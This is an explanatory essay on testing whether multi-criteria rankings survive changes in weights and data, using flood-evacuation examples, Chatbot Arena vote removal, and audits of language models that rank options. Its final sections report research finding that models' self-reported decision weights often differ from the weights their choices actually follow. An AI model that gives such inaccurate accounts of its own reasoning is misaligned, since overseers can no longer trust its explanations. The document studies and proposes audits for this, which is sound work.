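At weights of 0.4, 0.314 and 0.286, plans A and B tie at 68.9. Shifting weight from speed to lives produced a tie only after a move of 0.12, so a reviewer who tried only that shift would overestimate by 40% how far the weights can move before A loses its lead. The same calculation for plan C gives 12 / 90 = 0.133, so B is the closer rival. For 300 plans, the reviewer needs 299 of these divisions, which a spreadsheet can do at once.

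"Smallest" depends on how one measures a change. Many published tests let every weight be wrong by the same percentage. The worst case for plan A is then a cut in speed and a rise in both of the others, and its lead disappears at

lead / sum of (weight × size of difference) = 6 / (0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 30) = 6 / 26 = 23%

Plan C needs a 33% change in the flood weights to win, so a test that varies them by up to 20% will always put plan A first, however many runs it includes.

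### Trying every weighting

Another approach is to start with no weights and find which ones would favour each plan. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) developed this in *SMAA* as stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, for groups whose members can't or won't state their preferences. A computer draws a random set of weights, ranks the plans, and repeats this thousands of times. With three criteria, drawing the weights is like cutting a stick at two random points and using the lengths of the three pieces. About 10,000 draws are enough to estimate the share in which each plan ranks first to within roughly one percentage point.

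The method reports three things about each plan, for which Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, give the formulas. The acceptability share is the fraction of the sampled weightings under which the plan comes first. The central weight vector is the average of those weightings:

w_i = (1 / |W_i|) × Σ w, summed over all w in W_i

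where W_i is the set of sampled weightings that put plan i first. The confidence factor is the probability that the plan comes first at its own central weights, once the uncertainty in the scores is included.

With three plans and three criteria, simple geometry gives exact results.

| Plan | First | Second | Last | Central weights (lives, speed, affordability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 26% | 37% | 0.30, 0.56, 0.14 |
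| B | 26% | 49% | 26% | 0.62, 0.13, 0.25 |
| C | 37% | 26% | 38% | 0.17, 0.25, 0.59 |

Plan A's 38% is the share of possible priorities that would lead to plan A, not the probability that it is the best plan. Plan C's share is nearly as large. The central weights describe the typical priorities of a mayor who would choose each plan. A mayor who picks plan A typically puts more than half the weight on speed, which may be useful to know if she thinks of herself as putting lives first.

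The columns for second and last place come from *SMAA-2*, a 2001 extension of the method that addresses how counting only first places can favour extreme plans and overlook good compromises. Plan B has the smallest share of first places, but it is also the least likely to come last. A plan F that scored 65 on every criterion would never come first, because under any weighting at least one of the other three plans scores 66.7 or more. A reviewer who deleted every plan that never comes first would delete plan F, although it has no serious weakness.

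A plan's confidence factor is calculated at weights that already suit that plan, so it can be higher than the plan's chance of coming first at the declared weights. Suppose there is an even chance that plan A's speed score should be 70 instead of 90. At plan A's central weights, it wins with either score, so its confidence factor is 100%. At the declared weights, it loses to plan B if the score is 70, so its chance of coming first is only 50%.

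### Can the weightings vote?

A majority vote among weightings does not always produce an overall winner. *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013) compares two options by counting each set of weights as one vote. On the flood table, plan A ranks above plan C under 56% of weightings, C above B under 54%, and B above A under 54%. No plan beats both of the others, a problem known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox.

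Athanassoglou's remedy is Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that disagrees with the fewest pairwise votes. Here two orders tie for best, one with plan A first and the other with plan B first, so the mayor still has to choose between the two plans.

A stated priority has a much larger effect. Suppose the mayor says only that lives must weigh at least as much as each of the other criteria. This rules out two thirds of the weightings. Plan B, which had been last, wins in 70% of those that remain, and plan A wins in the other 30%. Plan C, which had been almost level with the leader, wins in none.

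But if she adds that speed matters at least as much as affordability, plan A wins 60% and plan B 40%. The advice changes again, and a staff that stopped asking after her first answer would recommend the wrong plan with some confidence. The reviewer should report the shares after each statement so that the mayor can see which of her answers determines the recommendation.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

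So far each plan has had a single set of scores. In a real flood the scores depend on what happens, and nobody may be able to say how likely each possibility is. Suppose the only road out of town might flood early. Using the declared weights, imagine these totals:

| Plan | Total if the road stays open | Total if it floods early | Regret if open | Regret if flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 42 | 0 | 20 |
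| B | 68 | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 62 | 62 | 12 | 0 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's total and the best total available in the same circumstances. The minimax regret rule, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities. Plan A's largest regret is 20, plan B's is 6 and plan C's is 12, so B is the choice under this rule.

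Minimax regret also works when the weights are unknown. A plan's largest regret always occurs when one criterion has all the weight, so the reviewer has only three cases to check. Plan A's largest regret is 60, when only affordability counts. The largest regret is 40 for plans B and C, and 25 for plan F, which scores 65 on everything. A reviewer using minimax regret would therefore choose plan F, even though its share in the acceptability analysis was zero. The two results don't conflict, because acceptability analysis measures how many of the possible weightings favour a plan, while minimax regret is based on how far a plan can score below the best alternative.

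Minimax regret has two drawbacks. It depends only on the worst case, however unlikely, and the winner can change because of plans that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a reckless plan G to the road example, with a total of 90 if the road stays open and 0 if it floods. The largest regrets become 20 for plan A, 22 for B, 28 for C and 62 for G, so plan A now wins, which is a rank reversal like those that rescaling causes.

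Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, handles the same uncertainty with less reliance on one rule. Analysts model how each plan performs in many possible futures, without first agreeing on how probable each future is. They look for the conditions under which the leading plan does badly, try to change the plan to do better under them, and run the model again. They can include unknown weights in the model along with unknown events.

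In the flood example, plan A has the highest expected total if the chance of early flooding is below 30%, plan B if it is between 30% and 50%, and plan C if it is higher. An engineer who can't give an exact probability may still be sure that it is below 30%. If she isn't, the planners could look for a version of plan A that does less badly when the road floods, perhaps by first moving the people who depend on that road. The method's weak point is that it can't find a failure in a future that nobody put into the model.

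### An even spread is also a choice

The result of an acceptability analysis depends on how the designer divided the criteria, even though the analysis treats all weightings alike. Suppose the flood tool splits "lives protected" into "residents protected" and "rescuers protected", and each plan gets the same score on both as it had on the original. The plans haven't changed, but an even spread over four weights instead of three gives lives half of the total weight on average, up from a third.

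| Criterion split in two | Plan A wins | Plan B wins | Plan C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| Lives protected | 34% | 48% | 18% |
| Speed | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Affordability | 16% | 19% | 64% |

Whoever draws up the list of criteria can make any of the three plans rank first. A reviewer should therefore check whether any two criteria measure nearly the same thing and, if so, repeat the test with them merged.

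Other designers deliberately depart from the even spread. When ranking people, Pelegrina and Pelissari count a sampled weighting more heavily if the ranking it produces treats disadvantaged groups more fairly. This is transparent, and may be desirable when a city ranks applicants for housing. But a candidate's share then depends partly on the outcome the designers wanted, so it no longer measures how much support the candidate has across different priorities.

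### A narrow range flatters the winner

Most published tests cover only weights close to the declared ones. Athanassoglou sets the width of this range with a single number, ε. Each criterion keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its declared weight, and the rest can be redistributed among the criteria in any way. The range therefore grows from the declared weights alone at ε = 0 to every possible weighting at ε = 1. He proves that when two options are compared, the share of weightings in the range that favor the leader at the declared weights never grows as ε increases.

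In his example, one option leads another by 2.625 to 2.5 under equal weights. The trailing option wins 9% of the weightings at ε = 0.1 and 46% at ε = 1, so an analyst could call the same lead robust or a coin toss, depending on the choice of ε. The comparison of the flood plans depends on ε in a similar way.

| ε | Lowest weights allowed (lives, speed, affordability) | Share of weightings in which plan A comes first |
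|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.18 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 | 88% |
| 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 55% |
| 1.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 38% |

So a vendor who wants to report a perfectly stable ranking can usually find a range that delivers one.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) uses six weighted criteria to rate industries out of 10 on how much of their business AI could transform. Barr shifted the weights by up to 0.05 in 10,000 random draws and concluded that the rankings are "determined by the data, not by weighting choices". Yet healthcare services scored 4.27 and construction 4.26, with simulated ranges of 3.97 to 4.57 and 3.90 to 4.61. By his formula, moving about 0.002 of weight from the criterion for automatable mental work to the one for regulation puts construction ahead. Barr also writes that no two of his main industries ever swapped places, but he reports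 an average shift of 0.19 positions, which would have been zero if no industry had moved.

The swap does little harm here because Barr suggests that investors skip industries scoring below 5.0, and both of these stay below that. He is also right that weights in this range can't close the gap between healthcare and financial services, at 7.83. But he supports his general claim with that wide gap, and a reviewer needs to look at the narrowest one.

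### Averages that hide the unstable cases

CAPE ranks software security flaws by how urgently they need patching. In *CAPE*, Podder, Koscinski and Ray (2026) tested it on 30 software projects, changing one of its four weights at a time by either halving it or raising it by half. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The median tau was at least 0.93 in every test, and they call the ranking stable.

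Rankings for some projects changed much more than the median suggests. When Podder and colleagues halved the weight on centrality, meaning how much of the program depends on the flawed part, tau fell below 0.90 in 10 of the 30 projects and reached 0.76 in the worst. A tau of 0.76 means that roughly one pair in eight changed order. Halving the weight on exploitability took 8 projects below 0.90. A security team has its own project to protect, so the stability of the median project doesn't help it. Podder and colleagues publish these figures in an appendix and conclude that the two weights deserve the most care.

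CAPE also shows that testing only the weights can miss other rules that affect the ranking. If a program can't reach a piece of flawed code, a separate rule usually multiplies the flaw's score by 0.40, and changing the four weights doesn't change that multiplier. Podder and colleagues tested the multiplier separately, from 0 to 1, and found that ranking quality was about the same across a broad band around 0.40. A reviewer should ask for a list of such rules, because one of them can decide the ranking even when changing the weights has little effect.

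The result also depends on which part of the ranking the test measures. Gomez and Castillo (2026), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes*, ranked twenty hospital tasks for automation, then varied all five weights by up to 20% in 2,000 draws. Agreement over the whole list was moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, while the top five tasks overlapped by 97.7% on average. The top five matter more to a hospital deciding where to start. But in the abstract, Gomez and Castillo misreport this average as the top five staying the same 97.7% of the time. Replacing one of the five tasks reduces the overlap to 80%, so an average of 97.7% suggests that a task dropped out in about one draw in nine. They do warn that larger errors in the weights could reorder the list and that the scores are illustrative.

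The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 135 countries, includes the most thorough of these recent tests. It gives government policy on AI a weight of 0.6, the work of civil society 0.1, and general conditions such as the rule of law 0.3. The team recalculated the ranking in 47 ways, changing the weights, the scales and the method of combining scores. Norway stayed first throughout the published range. China, in 42nd place, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, in 77th, from 48th to 79th.

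Those ranges are narrower than the full test would give. They come from 15 of the 47 versions, the ones closest to the index's own method, and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Even among these 15, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places. Adeleke and colleagues explain all this openly, but they exclude the versions that multiply scores, which changed the ranking most, because the index adds its scores. That is a fair way to show how uncertain the chosen method is, but not whether it was a good choice.

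The team also hopes to raise the 0.1 weight for civil society once better data are available. The low weight therefore reflects both the quality of the evidence and the importance of the subject, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

### What range to ask for

A reviewer should start from all possible weightings and exclude only those that conflict with what an accountable person has said. If the mayor has said that lives come first, the test should cover every weighting that puts lives first, including those that give lives a weight of 0.9.

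People can't state their weights precisely. One Finnish commander's weight on aircraft survival ranged from 0.44 to 0.79, depending on how the researchers asked. Testing changes of ±0.05 covers less than a third of that range, and even ±20% around its midpoint doesn't cover it all.

The other reason is that a range of ±20% around 0.4 assumes that 0.4 is roughly right. If the weight came from an entropy formula or a programmer's default, nothing supports that assumption, and the test measures stability around an arbitrary point. A narrow range makes sense only when there is a good reason for its centre, for example when a law fixes the weights or when the mayor gave nearly the same answer to several versions of the question.

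The reviewer should also ask for the smallest weight change that reverses the order of the top two plans, because the vendor can't improve that number by choosing a convenient range. For the flood it is 0.086, far less than the 0.35 by which the Finnish commander's answers varied, so the declared weights can't settle the choice between plans A and B. The staff can instead ask the mayor whether she would accept plan A's 40-point gain in speed over plan B in exchange for losing 10 points on lives protected and 30 on affordability. She can answer without assigning any weights.

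## How much evidence must be removed before the ranking flips?

A mayor who is sure of her criterion weights can still get the wrong plan if the scores are wrong, and the scores depend on data weights. Suppose plan A's score of 80 for lives protected is the average of 100, based on records of past floods, and 60, based on this year's road survey. Each source has half the weight only because the program averages whatever it receives.

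If the past records have a share s of the weight, plan A scores 60 + 40s for lives. With the declared criterion weights, its total is 66 + 16s. Plan B's total stays at 68 because its scores come from other data. The plans tie at s = 0.125, so the past records' share must fall from 0.5 to below 0.125 before plan B wins. Deleting the past records lowers plan A's total to 66, so it loses, while deleting the road survey raises it to 82. Plan A's lead depends on the past records, so the reviewer should find out whether the roads have changed since those floods.

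### Finding the records that matter most

The same test works on thousands of individual records. A reviewer gives every record a weight of 1, sets some weights to 0, recalculates ("refits") the estimates, and checks whether the order of the plans changes. Choosing which records to drop is hard because there are so many combinations. A set of 400 records contains more than a billion groups of four, and trying them all at one second per group would take over 33 years.

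Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, offer a shortcut called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. Let φ be plan A's lead over plan B, and w_n the weight of record n. Near the point where every weight is 1, the lead is roughly

φ(w) ≈ φ(1) + Σ (w_n − 1) × ψ_n

where ψ_n is the rate at which the lead grows as record n gains weight. Dropping record n therefore cuts the lead by about ψ_n. The program sorts the records by ψ_n, drops those that help plan A most, and refits once without them. If plan B now leads, the flip is certain, because the refit involves no approximation.

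If plan B doesn't lead, the result is less certain. In the flood example, ψ for the past records is 0.4 × (100 − 80) / 2 = 4 points, so the formula predicts that plan A would keep 70 points without them and still win, but it actually gets 66. The formula assumes small changes, and dropping one of two sources is a large change. A reviewer who refits only when the formula predicts a flip would miss this flip.

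Records can also mask one another, so that dropping any one of them changes little but dropping them all changes a lot. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found that several shortcuts missed real flips in ordinary regressions. The only method that passed all their tests was to drop the most influential record, refit, and repeat. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show that even this method can fail. In their five-point example, it first drops the most influential single point, which isn't in the most influential group of three. They also provide a fast exact search for some linear estimates. For a plain average, a reviewer can always find the worst case by dropping the highest values first.

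### Why a confidence interval doesn't show this

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if someone drew the data again at random. The removal test checks whether dropping a small, chosen share of the records would reverse the result. The two can disagree. Suppose a million trip records show that one route is faster by 0.02 minutes on average, and the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The average is 20 standard errors above zero, so random sampling is very unlikely to explain it. Yet dropping the 1% of trips that most favour the route makes the average negative. More data would shrink the standard error, but it wouldn't much change the share of trips that must be dropped, which depends on how large the average is compared with the standard deviation.

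Broderick and colleagues found such cases in published economics. In a study of small loans in Mexico, one household out of about 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on profit was positive or negative. Other results survived the removal of 5% or 10% of the data. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding fragile results, but would trust them less in a somewhat different population. That matters for the flood tool because the next flood will differ from the recorded ones.

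A search for the worst case will always find some records that matter more than others, so a reviewer needs to know how much influence is normal. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) develops a statistical test of whether a group of records has more influence than ordinary sampling would produce. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, ordinary least squares regression is stable when the number of dropped records is small compared with the total. A flip after a tiny removal is therefore not inevitable, so finding one is informative.

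### Two votes out of 57,477

The most striking test of a ranking concerns AI models themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores θ by assuming that

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

and choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applied the removal test to historical votes from the site and to several other rankings. They refitted the scores after each removal, so every flip they report is real, though smaller removals might also work.

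| Data | Records dropped to change the leader | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

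Removing the two votes from Chatbot Arena's data swapped the ranks of two versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, once on a request for help with Python packaging and once on a request for C++ project ideas. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, a newer model, it rated the losing answer clearly better both times. An upset like this affects Bradley–Terry scores more than an expected result does.

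Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the top model. Dropping a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. The site also publishes a ranking based on confidence intervals, which treats models as tied if their intervals overlap. Removing only 29 votes, or 0.05%, was still enough to change the top group in that ranking.

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is sturdier than Chatbot Arena because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also fairly sturdy with an AI judge. MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gap at the top may be wider. When the researchers deleted every Chatbot Arena match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. Deleting the second to fifth models raised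 this to 63, or 0.1% of the votes. So the close race explains some of Chatbot Arena's fragility, but MT-bench is much sturdier even after those models are deleted.

### From votes to plans

When a tool generates 300 plans, several near the top will often have almost equal scores, as the two versions of GPT-4 did. A reviewer could run the same test on these plans. The most useful output would be the list of influential records, because a person can read two votes or three traffic reports and judge whether they are mistakes. Huang and colleagues searched about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop, so computing time is not an obstacle if the tool uses a formula.

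The percentages don't apply to planning tools. Votes on Chatbot Arena are much alike, but a planning tool may hold a single report that the only bridge is closed, and dropping that report ought to change the ranking. Reviewers can use high influence to decide which record to verify, but it doesn't show that the record has too much weight. The consequences of a flip differ too. Two versions of GPT-4 are close substitutes, but evacuating tonight and evacuating in stages would put different people in danger, even if their totals are close.

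Medical guidelines may be a better comparison, because they often rest on a few dissimilar studies. Researchers test them with threshold analysis, which changes a study's result instead of deleting the study. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) ask how large the bias in a piece of evidence would have to be to change the decision, and what the new recommendation would be. In the flood case, plan B would tie if the past records' score fell from 100 to 70, or if the survey's fell from 60 to 30. An engineer can probably judge whether a survey could be wrong by 30 points more easily than whether its weight should be 0.5.

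### Leaving out whole sources

If a language model produces the ranking, there is no formula to refit, but the reviewer can remove one document from the prompt, ask again, and compare the answers. The reviewer should first run the full prompt several times, because the ranking may change even when the prompt does not. In a document-reading test in *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of control questions when the input was identical.

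Copies are a bigger problem. If a bridge closure appears in both a police log and a weather bulletin, removing either one changes nothing, and the reviewer may conclude that the closure didn't matter. Yuan and colleagues measured this with questions about long reports in which the required fact appeared more than once. They covered the passage listed as the evidence, then every copy they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. The test used only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, all chosen because copies existed, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises. In a separate sample of questions, about a fifth had a copy of a required fact outside the listed evidence.

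The reviewer should therefore remove every passage that states a fact, not just one document. Yuan and colleagues tried automating this with a model that searched for passages stating the same fact. Covering the passages it found closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering all known copies. Even a perfect search can't reveal which copy the model used to rank the options, but the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the ranking depends on the bridge being closed.

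Another approach divides credit among sources using Shapley values from game theory. A source's value is its average effect on the answer when sources are added one at a time, over every possible order. If either of two identical reports is enough to change the ranking, each gets half the credit, whereas removing one source at a time gives both zero. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that an exact calculation requires a run for every subset of documents. With 20 documents, that is more than a million runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that removing one source at a time is faster but less reliable when duplicated sentences remain.

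Credit scores can also mislead when reports repeat the same fact. If ten reports share a fact that decides the ranking, each may get only a tenth of the credit and look unimportant. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite, a tool that estimates each passage's effect by removing passages at random, a passage with copies elsewhere got about a third as much credit as one without copies.

### Repeated reports and the order of documents

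Duplicates can change the ranking as well as confuse the audit. If the flood tool averages every record it receives, sending it eight copies of the road survey with one set of past records would reduce the past records' share to 0.11, and plan B would win.

Language models are also sensitive to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Showing a social media user's claim twice was enough to reverse the preference for the government. Yet when two different users supported the claim in a single table, the models still preferred the government's claim. An intelligence analyst would do the opposite, because only a second witness adds evidence. Telling the models to ignore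 simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Additional training worked better, though Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model.

How text is divided into records can change its weight, even when nothing is repeated. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the same 160 words of evidence and varied only the number of records. Splitting one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the texts. Merging four sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. The four models tested were small, and larger ones may react less. Still, a programmer who decides how to split reports into records may be setting data weights without knowing it.

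Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by origin before the model sees them, so that each origin counts once. This requires knowing the origins, which the wording doesn't always reveal. Two similar reports may come from two patrols that saw the same thing, or from one patrol whose report another unit rewrote. A planning tool should record where each report came from, because a reviewer may be unable to work it out afterwards.

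*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that document order also matters, with models less likely to change their answer when the evidence confirming it comes first. It also found that repeated evidence had less influence when the documents already conflicted. The largest model tested gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes did the reverse. A reviewer can easily check for order effects by shuffling the documents, and for repetition effects by merging duplicates.

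### Can anyone trace the advice to training data?

A language model may also favour evacuation because of something in its training data, which changing the prompt cannot remove. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if its developers removed or reweighted a training example. In principle, this is the same test that Broderick and colleagues apply to economic data, but refitting a language model would mean training it again.

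Researchers can remove training data and measure the effect only with small models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks its method by removing the 20, 50 or 100 most influential training samples, at most 0.6% of the training set, and measuring how much less likely a given output becomes. The check covers four outputs and supports the method at that small scale, but it is weak evidence about a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

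*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting text make attribution less accurate. Results also depend on the attribution method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. A reviewer should be sceptical of a vendor who offers a single attribution score as proof that the training data didn't bias a plan. Most reviewers can't check such a score because they have neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model.

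### When both kinds of weight move

So far, the flood test has changed the data weights and kept the criterion weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose the mayor moves 0.10 from speed to lives, which is less than the 0.12 needed for a tie. The weights become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and plan A still leads 73 to 72. But the past records' share now only has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.45 for plan B to win.

If d is the criterion weight moved from speed to lives, the two plans tie when

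s = (2 + 70d) / (16 + 40d)

| Weight moved from speed to lives | Past records' share at which the plans tie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 |

A single duplicate can now affect the ranking. If the road survey is counted twice in the average, the past records' share drops to one third. Plan A still wins at the declared weights, but it loses if the mayor moves more than 0.06 of weight from speed to lives, which is half the shift needed before.

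Medical evidence shows similar interactions. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, studied a recommendation among six clot-dissolving treatments. One trial had compared three of them, which gave two results on a logarithmic scale. Treatment 5 would have become the best choice if one of these results alone had shifted by an implausible 5.28, or if both had shifted, by only 0.14 and 0.02. Testing one result at a time therefore understated how easily treatment 5 could become the best choice, although it did show that the recommendation was fragile, since a shift of 0.12 in the other result would have put treatment 4 first.

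A reviewer should therefore repeat the data test at several criterion weights that the mayor would accept, especially those that bring the plans closest to a tie. Otherwise a vendor could truthfully report that plan A stays first when 0.10 of weight moves from speed to lives, and that it stays first when the past records' share falls to 0.30, without mentioning that plan B wins by 3 points when both changes are made together.

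## Can a language model's weights be recovered from its choices or its own account?

Suppose the town replaces its flood tool with a language model, which reads the three plans and ranks plan A first. A reviewer then has no formula to test. The model can print a table that gives lives protected a weight of 0.4, speed 0.4 and affordability 0.2, but its ranking may follow other weights. The reviewer can still estimate the effective weights with a conjoint experiment, a method from market research and political science. The reviewer systematically varies several features of the plans and infers from the model's answers how much each feature counts.

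### Eight invented plans

A small version for the flood uses eight invented plans, one for each combination of a low score (40) and a high score (80) on the three criteria. The reviewer asks the model to rate each plan from 0 to 100, starting a new session every time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Ten ratings per plan make 80 requests. Suppose the averages come out like this:

| Lives protected | Speed | Affordability | Average rating |
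|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 43 |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 53 |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 29 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 | 51 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 35 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 61 |

The four plans with 80 for lives average 52, and the four with 40 average 28. The weight on lives is therefore

(52 − 28) / (80 − 40) = 0.6

Speed and affordability each have a weight of (44 − 36) / 40 = 0.2. Every combination appears once, so the other two criteria cancel out of each comparison, and a linear regression would give the same three weights. The printed table listed the wrong weights. With the weights calculated from the model's own ratings, plan B scores 76, plan A 72 and plan C 60.

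The ratings also contain an interaction, meaning the effect of one criterion depends on another. Going from 40 to 80 on speed adds 10 points when lives are at 80 but only 6 when lives are at 40. The weight of 0.2 averages these two effects. Plans A and B both protect many lives, so speed matters more in comparing them than that average suggests. Allowing for this cuts plan B's lead from 4 points to about 2.

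### When the model only chooses

Some tools pick a plan without rating it. The reviewer can then show the model many pairs of plans, record which one it picks, and fit a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃

Here p is the probability that the model picks the plan listed first, and each d is that plan's score on one criterion minus the other plan's score. A statistics program finds the β values that make the recorded choices most likely. β₀ measures any effect of being listed first. Dividing each of the other three β values by their sum gives the weights of the three criteria.

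Suppose the fit gives 0.09 for lives and 0.03 each for speed and affordability, with β₀ at zero. The weights are again 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Plan A differs from plan B by −10, +40 and −30, so the right-hand side is −0.9 + 1.2 − 0.9 = −0.6, and p is 35%. The model would prefer plan B but still pick plan A about one time in three, so it may have put plan A first by chance. If every β were ten times larger, the weights would be the same, but the model would pick plan A less than 1% of the time. The ratios of the β values give the model's priorities, and their overall size measures how consistently it follows them.

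The reviewer learns little from pairs in which one plan is better on everything, since almost any weights predict the same choice. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a conjoint study of GPT models judging immigrants, warns that random pairing produces many of these, along with pairs that hardly differ. An option's position can also affect the choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents shop from a page with two rows of four products. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product directly below it. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference, so the reviewer has to show every pair in both orders.

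### Weights that researchers planted

Checking whether such a fit recovers the right weights requires knowing them in advance. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore assigned the weights themselves. They invented 100 buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for features such as floor area and ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the buyers' choices. The models saw 50 choices per buyer but never the weights.

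The researchers then collected 50 new choices per buyer and fitted a logistic regression to them. The fitted weights correlated 0.84 with the planted ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations probably understate the regression's accuracy, because the models may have learned some of the planted weights imperfectly, which would also lower the correlations.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models, in separate sessions, how heavily they were weighting each feature. These reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the fitted weights. The original models, which hadn't trained on the choices, scored only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos could not have produced correlations this high. But even at 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

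Training the models on correct reports for half the buyers improved their reports for the other half, raising the correlations with the fitted weights to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) praise the controls in this experiment but note that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring the decision as they made it. Plunkett and colleagues concede this. The source doesn't matter to a reviewer if the model's report is accurate, but it is hard to know when it is accurate.

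Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, show that a model's reports can differ greatly from its choices. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and saved copies of it during training. An early copy's choices correlated 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. For a later copy the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained either copy to report. The two copies would seem much alike to someone who saw only their choices. By the end of training, the reports of two smaller Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, correlated negatively with their choices, for reasons the researchers can't explain.

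Atkinson and colleagues examined the models' internals and could partly tell which ones reported their weights accurately. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting shared more internal components, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped too much for this measure to certify that any single model reports accurately, and most reviewers have no access to a commercial model's internals.

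### The reason a model names

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied ordinary models, which have no planted weights. They gave the models pairs of options rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They tested eight settings of four model families on problems about drugs, public policy and software. For each subject, they used 400 problems to fit the weights and 100 to test them. Each problem appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the options, and each model answered each version three times.

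The fitted equation predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems, and equal weights did 11% worse. Dawes's case for equal weights was about small samples, but each fit here used 4,800 answers to estimate four weights, which favored the fitted weights. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most, and their answer matched the decisive attribute in the equation 61.0% of the time.

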